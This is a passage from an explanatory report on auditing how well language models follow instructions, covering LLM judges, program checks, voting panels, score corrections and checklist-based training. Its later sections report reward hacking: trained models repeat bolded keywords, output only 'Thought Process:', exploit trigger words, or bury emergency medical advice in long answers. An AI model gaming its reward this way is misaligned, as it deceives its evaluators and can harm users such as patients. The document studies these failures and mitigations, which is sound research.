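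Longer instructions can also lower accuracy. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 99.6% with the basic prompt and 82.3% with the long one. The long prompt changed 16.1% of its verdicts from true to false and only 2.0% from false to true, so it mostly became too strict. GPT-5.5's score fell only from 100% to 98%.

Rewording the checks has a similar limit. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 clarified the criteria without seeing any human labels. Five judges then agreed more with one another but no more with people. A clearer check helps only if it matches what people had in mind, and an auditor needs some human verdicts to find that out.

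### Repeated votes and panels of judges

A judge may give different verdicts on different runs, so another way to improve accuracy is to ask it several times and take the majority. If the chance of a correct verdict on a check is p, the chance that at least two of three independent votes are correct is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.8, this gives 0.90, so voting helps. For p = 0.4, it gives 0.35, so voting makes a wrong verdict more likely.

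Both effects appear in RuVerBench. On coding records, five votes instead of one raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's balanced accuracy by 4.3 points and Kimi K2.6's by 3.0. Most of the gain came within three to five votes. On research reports, no judge gained more than 1.2 points. GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.6 points on coding records with three votes but lost 3.6 with nine. It was wrong in most of its nine runs on about a fifth of the checks. On those checks, a single vote was right only 10.5% of the time, so adding votes made a correct majority even less likely.

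Some judges also vary too little between runs for voting to matter, because they will repeat most of their mistakes. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed on 97.2% of checks over eight runs.

A panel of different models should work better if the models make different mistakes. Peng and colleagues report that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding records. These overlaps are low, but independent errors would overlap even less. Suppose two judges are each wrong on 10% of checks. By chance, both would be wrong on 1% of checks and at least one on 19%, an overlap of about 5%. If Peng and colleagues measured overlap this way, their judges shared several times as many errors as chance would predict.

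Other studies find much stronger dependence. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), highly accurate judges made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, even when they came from different companies. A standard formula shows what this does to a panel of k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ:

effective number of independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

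*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between its nine judges, which made them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items.

Panels of model judges have added little accuracy in practice. *SLMJury* (2026) tried all ten possible panels of three from its five best small judges. The best panel scored 89.61%, and the best single judge scored 89.55% at a third of the cost. Letting the judges debate was worse, partly because a confident but wrong judge could persuade one that had been right. Rao and Callison-Burch also found no panel significantly more accurate than its best member.

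A panel can still help, mainly by showing which verdicts need another look. Pan and colleagues tested four judges on 506 difficult cases that people had labeled. When all four agreed, they were right 96.6% of the time. When they disagreed, the majority was right only 69.5% of the time, while the best single judge, o3, was right 79.9% of the time.

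## Which checks should go to code, to a model or to a person?

Many prompts mix requirements that a program can count or match with others that depend on meaning, so an audit can give each check to the method that suits it:

1. Decide whether a fixed rule can settle the check.
2. If it can, give the check to a program.
3. If the check depends on meaning, give it to a judge.
4. Combine the verdicts, taking account of checks that depend on others.
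5. Pass the doubtful verdicts to a person.

*AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for companies that use AI, puts programs first to avoid a judge's cost and variation.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) warns against disguising a judgment as a rule. For example, a model that writes checks could turn "the answer correctly describes the man's clothes" into a true/false value for a program to test. The check would look exact, but a person or model would still have to judge whether the description was correct. The paper's method therefore gives the model that writes the checks only the programs that suit the task.

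Assigning whole categories of requirements to one method is also too coarse. *MAXIFE* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark in 23 languages, divides 11 categories between programs and a judge, but one category, "marks", appears on both lists. *AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents, instead records a method for each requirement, and some requirements use a mixed method.

### Routing the hotel checks

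The eight hotel checks could go to these methods:

| Check | Method | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hotel reviews? | Judge | Reads the text |
| 2. Ten reviews, ten customers? | Program | Counts the labels and the different numbers |
| 3. One sentence each? | Program | Counts the sentence endings in each review |
| 4. Five positive, five negative? | Judge, then program | Judge labels each review, program counts the labels |
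| 5. CUSTOMER and a number? | Program | Compares the start of each review with the pattern |
| 6. Summary after the reviews? | Program, then judge | Program looks for further text, judge decides whether it is a summary |
| 7. Summary of two sentences? | Program | Counts, if check 6 passes |
| 8. Sentiment and key points? | Judge | Compares the summary with the reviews, if check 6 passes |

In this answer, nothing follows CUSTOMER 10, so the program settles check 6 on its own, and checks 7 and 8 need no further work. The judge needs to assess only checks 1 and 4.

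For check 4, the judge labels each review as positive, negative or unclear. The auditor can leave the target of five positive and five negative reviews out of the judge's prompt so that the target can't influence the labels. If one label is unclear, a person has to read only one sentence. This method removes counting errors but not labeling errors. If the judge labels each review correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, all ten labels are right only 82% of the time.

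A program's precision can be lost when its score is converted to a pass or fail. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) used programs to check format and wording, and GPT-4o-mini to check meaning. Each program scored compliance from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.5 or more counted as a pass. If a program for check 3 returned the share of reviews that were one sentence long, the hotel answer would score 0.9 and pass.

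The auditor can run the judge several times to find the verdicts that need a person. *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (2025) assessed each software requirement three times, recorded a definite verdict only if all three assessments agreed, and counted the rest as inconclusive. A person should also check some of the unanimous verdicts, because judges often repeat their mistakes.

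### VerIF: programs for rules, a reasoning model for the rest

In *VerIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested this division of labor on pairs of answers. The checker had to choose the answer that followed the prompt better. Programs checked length, format and keywords, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B checked style and content. The table shows how often each method chose correctly for each kind of requirement the worse answer broke.

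| Method | Length, format, keywords | Style, content | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs only | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| QwQ-32B only | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Both | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

Some scores are far below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because ties counted as errors. Each method did much better on its own kind of requirement, and combining them kept most of both advantages.

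VerIF uses these verdicts to train models. The programs give an answer a score of 1 if it meets all the requirements they check and 0 otherwise. QwQ-32B does the same for the remaining requirements. The final score is the average of the two, so it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, and an auditor can learn little from it about what went wrong.

A model trained with VerIF, which uses both programs and QwQ-32B to check requirements, passed 84.5% of IFEval's prompts. Using QwQ-32B to check every requirement gave 81.7%, and using programs alone gave 74.7%. On CFBench, however, a model trained only on QwQ-32B's checks of style and content scored 73%, compared with 72% for the full method, so the researchers' conclusion that removing any part of VerIF makes the trained model worse doesn't hold on every test.

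### NSVIF: turning a prompt into logic

In VerIF, somebody has already sorted the requirements by the time checking begins. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, present NSVIF, which starts from any prompt and answer. "Neuro-symbolic" means that it combines neural networks, here language models, with explicit rules and logic. It works in three stages:

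1. A language model lists the requirements and writes a logical formula that connects them.
2. A model classifies each requirement as "logic" or "semantic". For a logic requirement, such as a keyword, it writes a Python program. For a semantic one, such as tone, it writes a short yes/no question for a judge.
3. Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, combines the verdicts and determines whether the answer satisfies the whole formula.

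The formula matters when a prompt contains alternatives. For the earlier painting prompt, where the language of the answer depends on whether the painting contains an animal, the formula is:

(animal AND English) OR (NOT animal AND Chinese)

With the formula, an answer has to satisfy only the branch that applies. A plain list would require both languages, so every answer in a single language would fail one requirement. NSVIF also reports which requirement failed and the program or judge's reasoning behind that verdict.

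If a program crashes, the model gets three attempts by default to repair it. After that, a judge decides the check instead.

Su and colleagues built VIFBENCH, a test set of 820 answers to English writing prompts. Each prompt has two to ten requirements. By their labels, 391 answers meet every requirement and 429 break at least one. The table compares five ways of using GPT-4.1 to decide whether an answer passes as a whole.

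| Method | Bad answers passed (of 429) | Good answers failed (of 391) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge with two examples | 347 | 2 | 57% |
| Judge with an automatically optimized prompt | 41 | 173 | 74% |
| Three judge roles that debate | 117 | 60 | 78% |
| NSVIF with a judge for every requirement | 81 | 49 | 84% |
| Full NSVIF | 23 | 18 | 95% |

The plain judge passed 81% of the bad answers. The optimized prompt made it much stricter, but it then rejected 44% of the good ones. Splitting the prompt and using the formula brought accuracy to 84%, and adding programs raised it to 95%.

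However, the test favors NSVIF. Only two kinds of requirement in the test, tone and topic, concern meaning. To produce bad answers, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 a prompt that omitted a requirement a program can check, so the deliberate failures all concern things that programs check well. The gain would probably be smaller on prompts that mostly ask for content.

NSVIF also needs a model that can tell the two kinds of requirement apart. GPT-4o-mini found all the requirements in 734 of the 820 prompts, but in 508 it misclassified at least one. It sometimes wrote a program that checked the topic by searching for a word such as "education". Su and colleagues report that NSVIF did worse than the plain judge with this model, based on an F1 of 37.3% against 66.6%. But F1 here measures success at recognizing good answers, so a judge that passes almost everything can score well. NSVIF had the higher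 accuracy, at 60.4% against 54.1%.

### What still went wrong

NSVIF with GPT-4.1 passed 23 bad answers, all for the same reason. The model had to copy each answer into the checking program, and it changed the text while copying. The altered copy met the requirements, although the original didn't. NSVIF's prompt requires this copying "to ensure soundness of checking results". Having the program read the original answer from a file would be safer, because no model would retype it.

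The 18 good answers that failed did so for more varied reasons. In 12 cases, the judge was wrong about tone or topic. In four, the model couldn't produce a working program and the judge used instead made a mistake. One answer failed because of a requirement that the prompt didn't contain, and one because of another altered copy.

Models may invent requirements more often when prompts are less tidy. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that models often invent them, and recommends writing the checks from the task alone. If a model writes and applies the checks in one call, it tends to tailor them to the behavior it is assessing. NSVIF makes separate calls, but it shows the answer to the model that lists the requirements.

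### IF-Critic: programs in training, a model in use

NSVIF and VerIF run programs during the check, while *IF-CRITIC* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) uses programs mainly to prepare training data. Its 14-billion-parameter model, IF-Critic, reads a prompt, an answer and a checklist, then in one pass writes an explanation and a yes/no verdict for each check.

DeepSeek-R1 wrote five critiques of each training answer, and two other models removed critiques with faulty explanations. For length requirements, a model picked out the relevant text, a program measured it, and DeepSeek-R1 corrected its critique to match the measurement. The researchers then took the majority verdict on each check and discarded verdicts with less than 75% agreement. In a manual inspection of 353 checks, 96% of the remaining verdicts were correct.

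IF-Critic had an average F1 of 0.866 across four test sets, with met and unmet requirements weighted equally, compared with 0.857 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.849 for o4-mini. Removing the length measurements from data preparation reduced IF-Critic's performance more than removing any other single step.

However, IF-Critic still has to count without help when it is in use. Multi-IF, one of the four sets, consists entirely of requirements that code can check. IF-Critic's F1 on unmet requirements in that set was 0.844, below o4-mini's 0.900. IF-Critic therefore makes more sense as the judge in a mixed system, where code handles such checks, than as a replacement for one.

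### Evidence before the verdict

A judge can also give a verdict without finding evidence for it. The judge's prompt in *RubricArmor* (2026) therefore covers one check at a time and requires a concrete reason before the verdict. The judge must rely on the answer's actual text, not on statements about it such as "this summary has two sentences".

In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) also verify the reasons. Their system, Sauron, assesses AI agents that carry out tasks such as updating a budget report. The evidence may be in the agent's reply, the files it changed or the record of its actions.

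For each check, one model searches these sources and proposes a claim, along with the exact location of its evidence. The system then retrieves the source and tests the claim. A program compares exact values, while a separate model call, given only the claim and the passage, decides whether the passage supports a looser claim. The system accepts a verdict only if verified claims support it, and stores those claims as a receipt. In one example, the saved report gave Amazon spending as $1,147, but the account data showed $1,832.48, so the check that the two matched failed.

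If the search runs out of time or budget, the check counts as unmet and gets a marker for missing evidence. An auditor should report these cases as "cannot tell".

Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 637 matched pairs, each with a faulty case and a sound one. For example, one reply in a pair had an added claim about an action the agent never took, while the other had an added claim that the record supported. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the sound cases. When it could read the full record, Rao and Callison-Burch's Autorubric software detected 84% and raised false alarms on 13%. The faults were artificial, so these rates may not hold for real ones.

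Sauron's verdicts differed from the human labels on 65 of 2,586 checks. In 48 of those cases, Sauron applied the check more strictly than people did, often failing an agent over literal wording or one part of a sentence. In 62 of the 65, the difference was over what the check meant, so more evidence would not have resolved it.

A simpler version is enough for a written answer. The judge quotes the sentence that supports its verdict, and a program confirms that the sentence appears in the answer. The missing summary leaves the judge nothing to quote, but the program can show that the answer ends with CUSTOMER 10.

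### Testing the checks before use

Matched cases are also a good way to test a checklist. The software in *Cowork-Gym* (2026) creates office tasks for AI agents, and it runs its checks on a reference solution and on deliberate failures before using them.

For the hotel prompt, the auditor can delete the second sentence from CUSTOMER 7 and add this summary: "Guests praised the comfort, breakfast and staff. Others complained about noise, cold water, an unexpected charge and slow check-in." The answer should now pass all eight checks, which would also confirm that the requirements are compatible. If nobody can write an answer that passes, either the requirements conflict or a check is faulty.

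The next step is to break one thing at a time:

| Change to the good answer | Checks that should fail |
|---|---|
| Delete CUSTOMER 6 | 2 and 4 |
| Restore the second sentence from CUSTOMER 7 | 3 |
| Change "CUSTOMER 3" to "GUEST 3" | 5 |
| Add a third sentence to the summary | 7 |
| Delete the summary | 6, with 7 and 8 not applicable |

The third change may reveal a fault in the program for check 2. If the program counts only labels that begin with CUSTOMER, it will find nine reviews instead of ten. The auditor should also try unusual but valid answers, such as labels in bold or a review that mentions "St. Mary's Hotel".

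Invented cases contain only the problems the auditor thought of, so a person should also label a sample of real answers without seeing the verdicts. The auditor can then report false passes as a share of unmet requirements and false fails as a share of met ones.

A single agreement rate can hide a large difference between false passes and false fails. Purpura and colleagues had two people label 250 of their judge's verdicts. The judge agreed with them at rates of 0.82 and 0.83, which means 17 or 18 disagreements per 100 verdicts. In the main results, the judge passed about 94% of its checks. If it passed a similar share of the labeled sample, at most six of those disagreements were false fails and at least 11 were false passes.

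The sample needs enough unmet requirements to estimate the checker's false-pass rate. If a checker makes no errors on n cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 3/n. A checker with no false passes on 60 unmet requirements could therefore still have a false-pass rate of 5%. To rule out a rate above 1%, the auditor needs about 300 unmet requirements with no false passes.

### When is the extra accuracy worth the cost?

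With GPT-4.1, the full NSVIF used about 159,000 input tokens per answer, while the plain judge used about 1,000. The version without programs used about 1,500 input tokens and 800 output tokens. That version is a reasonable choice for a small audit, since the full NSVIF uses about a hundred times as many input tokens to gain 11 points of accuracy.

Most of this expense comes from using a model to write new programs for every answer. VerIF has a model write the programs once for each prompt and reuses them for every answer to that prompt. The researchers read these programs and found almost no errors. A common requirement, such as a word limit, needs only one program for all prompts.

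In VerIF, the judge model, QwQ-32B, took up roughly 80% of the time for each training step. It ran on eight graphics processors and needed about 180 seconds to score 512 answers. A smaller judge trained on QwQ-32B's verdicts took 120 seconds on one processor, a twelfth of the processor time, but the model trained with it passed 80.0% of IFEval's prompts instead of 84.5%.

Verifying evidence also costs money. Without this step, Sauron was 40% cheaper, but its F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.93. That tradeoff may be acceptable when comparing models over thousands of checks. It is harder to justify when one false pass could do serious harm, as with the peanut recipe. There, a person should read the ingredients regardless of the program's and the judge's results.

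## How far do checking errors distort scores and training?

Wrong verdicts can distort a comparison between models even when there are thousands of checks, because a checker that overlooks failures helps weak models more than strong ones. Let p be the share of requirements that a model really meets, a the checker's accuracy on met requirements, and b its accuracy on unmet ones. The checker confirms a share a of the met requirements and wrongly confirms a share 1 − b of the unmet ones. The observed pass rate, q, is therefore

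q = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − b)

Suppose a checker with a = 0.95 and b = 0.70 assesses two models, one much better than the other.

| | Better model | Weaker model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Rightly confirmed | 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 | 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.570 | |
| Wrongly confirmed | 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.030 | 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.120 | |
| Observed pass rate | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.195 |

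The gap shrinks from 30 points to 19.5. Most of the change comes from the weaker model, which gains 9 points because it has more failures for the checker to miss.

Rearranging the formula gives q = (1 − b) + p(a + b − 1), so the measured gap between any two models is the true gap multiplied by a + b − 1, here 0.65. This factor equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. A judge with a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, like Gemini 3.1 Pro on research reports, would preserve 89% of a gap, while one with 56%, like GPT-4o on the hard part of Pan and colleagues' test, would preserve 12%.

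Errors affect the all-pass rate more severely, because one wrong verdict can change the result for a whole answer. Suppose the checker above judges eight requirements independently and correctly passes each met requirement 95% of the time. An answer that meets all eight then has a 66% chance of a perfect result (0.95⁸), and an answer that fails one has a 21% chance (0.95⁷ × 0.30). Among 100 answers of each kind, about 87 would get a perfect result, including 21 that failed a requirement.

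### Correcting a pass rate

An auditor who knows a and b can solve the formula for the true pass rate:

p = (q − 1 + b) / (a + b − 1)

For the weaker model, this gives (0.69 − 1 + 0.70) / 0.65 = 0.60. The correction works only if a + b is greater than 1. If a + b equals 1, the checker is equally likely to confirm met and unmet requirements, so its verdicts give no information about whether a requirement was met.

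The auditor must estimate a and b from answers that people have labeled. With 60 unmet requirements in the sample, an estimate of b = 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.06. Changing b by one standard error in either direction gives the weaker model a corrected score between 0.56 and 0.63. A corrected score above 1 is a sign that the estimates may not apply to the answers being scored.

The correction also assumes that a and b are the same for every model, which may not be true. Suppose two models both meet 80% of requirements, but the second model's failures are harder to detect, so the checker catches 50% of them, compared with 70% of the first model's. The observed scores are 0.82 and 0.86. If the auditor uses b = 0.70 for both, the corrected scores are 0.80 and 0.86, so the correction widens the false gap between the models from 0.04 to 0.06.

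A judge's error rates also change with the subject. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's verdicts with the majority vote of three stronger judges. On medical prompts, false passes made up 10.3% of all checks and false fails 6.8%. These errors partly cancelled out, so the judge inflated the pass rate by only 3.5 points. On science prompts, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%, which inflated the pass rate by 15.4 points. A correction based on the medical prompts would have been far too small for the science ones.

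### The same answers, 25 points apart

Pan and colleagues had judges assess whole checklists without reasoning for a single set of CFBench answers, all by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The answers scored 55% with GPT-5.1 as judge and 80% with GPT-4o. This 25-point spread is about as large as the gap between Llama-3-8B-Instruct's and GPT-4o's own scores on the harder half of CFBench, so changing the judge can change a score as much as changing the model being tested.

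When the judges assessed each check separately and reasoned before deciding, the scores ranged from 62% to 74%, so the gap fell to 12 points. Pan and colleagues had no human labels for these answers, so the comparison doesn't show which score is right. GPT-5.1 was the more accurate judge on the hard part of their main test, which makes its lower score somewhat more believable. Scores from different judges aren't comparable, and neither are scores from the same judge used in different ways.

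### Training on checklist scores

Developers also use verdicts to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a checker gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones.

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues used checklists for 130,000 prompts from real conversations to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

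1. The model writes two answers to each prompt.
2. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scores each answer on each check from 0 to 100. It does this 25 times, and the researchers take the average.
3. If a program can test the requirement exactly, its result (0 or 100) counts for half of the score on that check.
4. A weighted average over the checks gives each answer one score.
5. The researchers keep the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one check, and train the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

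The following table compares this method with two others. One used the same judge without a checklist, and the other used Skywork, a reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people will prefer). FollowBench tests models on prompts with a growing number of requirements, and the table shows all-pass rates for it. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a model's answers to general requests beat GPT-4's.

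| Training signal | IFEval, strict | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Judge without checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklist scores | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Checklist training was the only method that didn't lower any of these scores. Using the same judge without a checklist gave worse results on all five benchmarks, so the benefit came from the checklist and not just the larger model. However, the largest gain was on InFoBench, which also scores answers with checklists. The gain on strict IFEval was negligible, and Skywork did much better on AlpacaEval.

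Including programs in the reward didn't always help. When Viswanathan and colleagues trained the base version of the model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, its FollowBench score was 51.7 with programs and 55.3 without them.

Skywork identified the better of two answers more accurately than checklist scores did in every category reported for both, yet training with Skywork produced a model that followed instructions less well. A checker's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor guide to how useful it will be in training.

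### Models that learn the benchmark

A model can also improve on a benchmark by learning its particular requirements instead of learning to follow instructions in general. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* with IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 types of requirement that do not appear in IFEval. Many models scored above 80% on IFEval at the time, but leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench.

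Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit IFEval's 25 types of requirement. Overfitting probably explains part of the lower scores on IFBench, but IFBench's requirements are also harder. For example, one requires two statements for every question, and another requires every Nth word to be in French. A model that had never seen either benchmark would probably still do worse on IFBench than on IFEval.

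Their training experiments are better evidence of overfitting. In one, they trained models on IFEval's types of requirement but changed the numbers. For example, the training prompts set a maximum of between 20 and 40 sentences, while the test prompts set a maximum of between 1 and 20. These models did worse on IFEval than models trained on the test's range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test's numbers did about as well as those trained on the test's range, and often better.

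Pyatkin and colleagues also used checker programs to train a version of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. In one training example, the user asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit. The answer must also use "interview" at least five times, include four other keywords, highlight at least six sections and have at least 972 words. A trained model repeated the keywords in bold over and over without solving the problem.

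To prevent this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model that rated each answer as a whole. An answer that earned any reward from the programs gained another point if its rating was above 7 and lost half a point otherwise. An answer that earned nothing from the programs got no extra points, however high its rating.

| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
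| Programs only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Programs and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Adding the reward model to the combined reward restored most of the lost quality on general requests, but the trained model also lost most of its gains on IFBench.

IFEval and IFBench are now both close to saturated. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, gives a top IFEval score of 95.0% and an average of 84.4% for 64 models. IFEval's faulty prompts cap strict scores at about 98%, so the best models have little room to improve. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester of AI models, removed IFBench from its overall index because the benchmark no longer distinguished the leading models well enough. Grok 4.3 has the highest score in Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, at 83.3%, and the next two models have 82.9%. We can't tell from these scores alone how many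 of the remaining failures are the models' mistakes and how many are errors by the checking programs.

### Why false passes do more harm in training

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of how checking errors affect training. It finds that the outcome depends more on whether the model can learn to cause the errors than on how often the checker is wrong.

Random errors mostly slow learning. Common training methods compare each answer's reward with the average reward for the same prompt. This cancels the constant 1 − b in the formula for q and leaves the useful signal multiplied by a + b − 1, the same factor that shrinks the gap between two models' scores. The model still learns in the right direction if this factor is positive, learns nothing if it is zero, and learns to give wrong answers if it is negative.

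Training can sometimes succeed despite many random errors in the rewards. In one of the studies, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test even though the researchers had reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were reversed, which the formula doesn't predict.

False passes also harm training more than false fails do. In a study of code generation where a + b − 1 was 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false fails, 14.6 when most were false passes, and 20.8 with correct rewards.

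The worst errors are false passes that the model can learn to trigger. In a controlled arithmetic experiment, the checker wrongly rewarded answers that contained the word "python", and the trained model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When the checker wrongly rewarded answers that started with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

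This also happens with real judges. One judge tended to pass answers that began as if about to reason through the problem. After training, 94% of the model's outputs were just the words "Thought Process:".

A false fail withholds a reward the model deserved, so it doesn't directly encourage a wrong answer. It can still teach odd habits. In one experiment, the checker rejected answers in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese. Ordinary false fails also lower scores. One model averaged 51.8% when it trained with a rule-based checker and 54.5% after researchers repaired the false fails.

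Faults in a checklist can matter as much as faults in the verdicts. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, incomplete checklists lowered a model's score only gradually, but reversed checks cut it from 23.4 to 2.9. A prohibition would become a reversed check if it were worded so that "yes" meant the answer broke the rule.

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and code, where the checker usually tests one final answer. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. The broad pattern probably holds for checklists, but the exact figures may differ.

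### Higher scores and worse answers

To test checklist training directly, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. At regular intervals, they had three stronger judges reassess the checks that the model had just learned to pass, and they counted a pass as wrong if all three judges rejected it.

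With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of new passes that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science, so the model was increasingly learning the judge's mistakes. On HealthBench, the trained model reached its best score after 200 training steps and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share of wrong new passes stayed between 15% and 28% across the two subjects, with no upward trend, and the model kept improving on HealthBench.

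The wrong passes fell into three groups. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a compound check. In 35%, the judge treated something as stated when the answer only implied it or left it out. In the other 29%, the judge accepted a related idea or a match on the general topic. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors.

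A more accurate judge solved only part of the problem. Strong judges preferred the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B when they used the checklists, but when they compared answers without them, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts, according to Gupta and Joshi. Mahmoud and colleagues found that training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most of the checks rewarded including a point, so training favored answers with more claims.

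*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the same problem and attributes much of it to how the verdicts are combined into a score. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical checklists, using a weighted sum as the reward. The model's score on HealthBench's detailed checklists rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, which physicians had written to test whether an answer makes the right decision for the patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

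After training, the model's answers were about four times as long. In one case, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. The model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required it not to bury the referral in a long text.

The researchers found the incentive before any training by making small changes to the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring the effect on the reward. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore leave out that advice and still score higher by mentioning a relevant term.

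Length alone doesn't explain the lower score on the physicians' criteria, because cutting the answers by 42% did not restore it. Two judges who saw no checklist preferred the untrained model's medical answers, but they almost always preferred the trained model's answers in creative and other writing tasks. Checklist training is most likely to make answers worse when one decision matters far more than the other requirements.

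### What can developers do about it?

Grouping the checks can reduce the incentive to collect easy points. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a model sorts each prompt's checks into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns credit for a group only if it passes every check in it and does not trigger the group's failure clause.

Suppose a group of three checks earns credit only when an answer passes all three. If the model has independent chances of 90% and 80% of passing the first two, passing the third earns the credit 72% of the time. If those chances are 20% and 10%, passing the third earns it only 2% of the time. The model therefore gains more from completing a nearly finished group than from passing isolated checks.

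With this method, Qwen3-4B scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria and 35.0 on the checklist, up from 26.0 and 32.1 with the weighted sum. The untrained model, however, scored 54.1 on the physicians' criteria. A language model, not physicians, applied both sets of criteria.

Another option is to stop training before the model learns too many of the judge's mistakes. The reward keeps rising, so it can't show when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues instead used a measure that doesn't need a second judge. They had the model write answers with the checklist in view, then compared how likely it was to write those same answers with and without the checklist. The difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the requirements unprompted. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of when the three stronger judges scored the answers highest.

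*Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge every 20 steps. A growing gap suggests that the model is exploiting the training judge. To counter this, the paper randomly leaves out some checks at each step, so the checklist varies during training. This makes it harder for the model to specialize in a few easy checks, but it doesn't add checks that were missing from the original list.

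Repairing the judge helps only with known errors. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers retrained a judge on phrases that had fooled it. This prevented all eight collapses that false passes had caused in earlier runs. But when the researchers searched for new phrases, they found some that fooled the repaired judge 9% to 31% of the time.

Developers can also repair the checklist. *RubricArmor* looks for faults in the checks before training begins, while *MetaRubric* (2026) revises them during training in response to the model's errors. *MetaRubric* is designed to preserve the original requirements. Without that restriction, the revised checks could train the model to meet demands the user never made.
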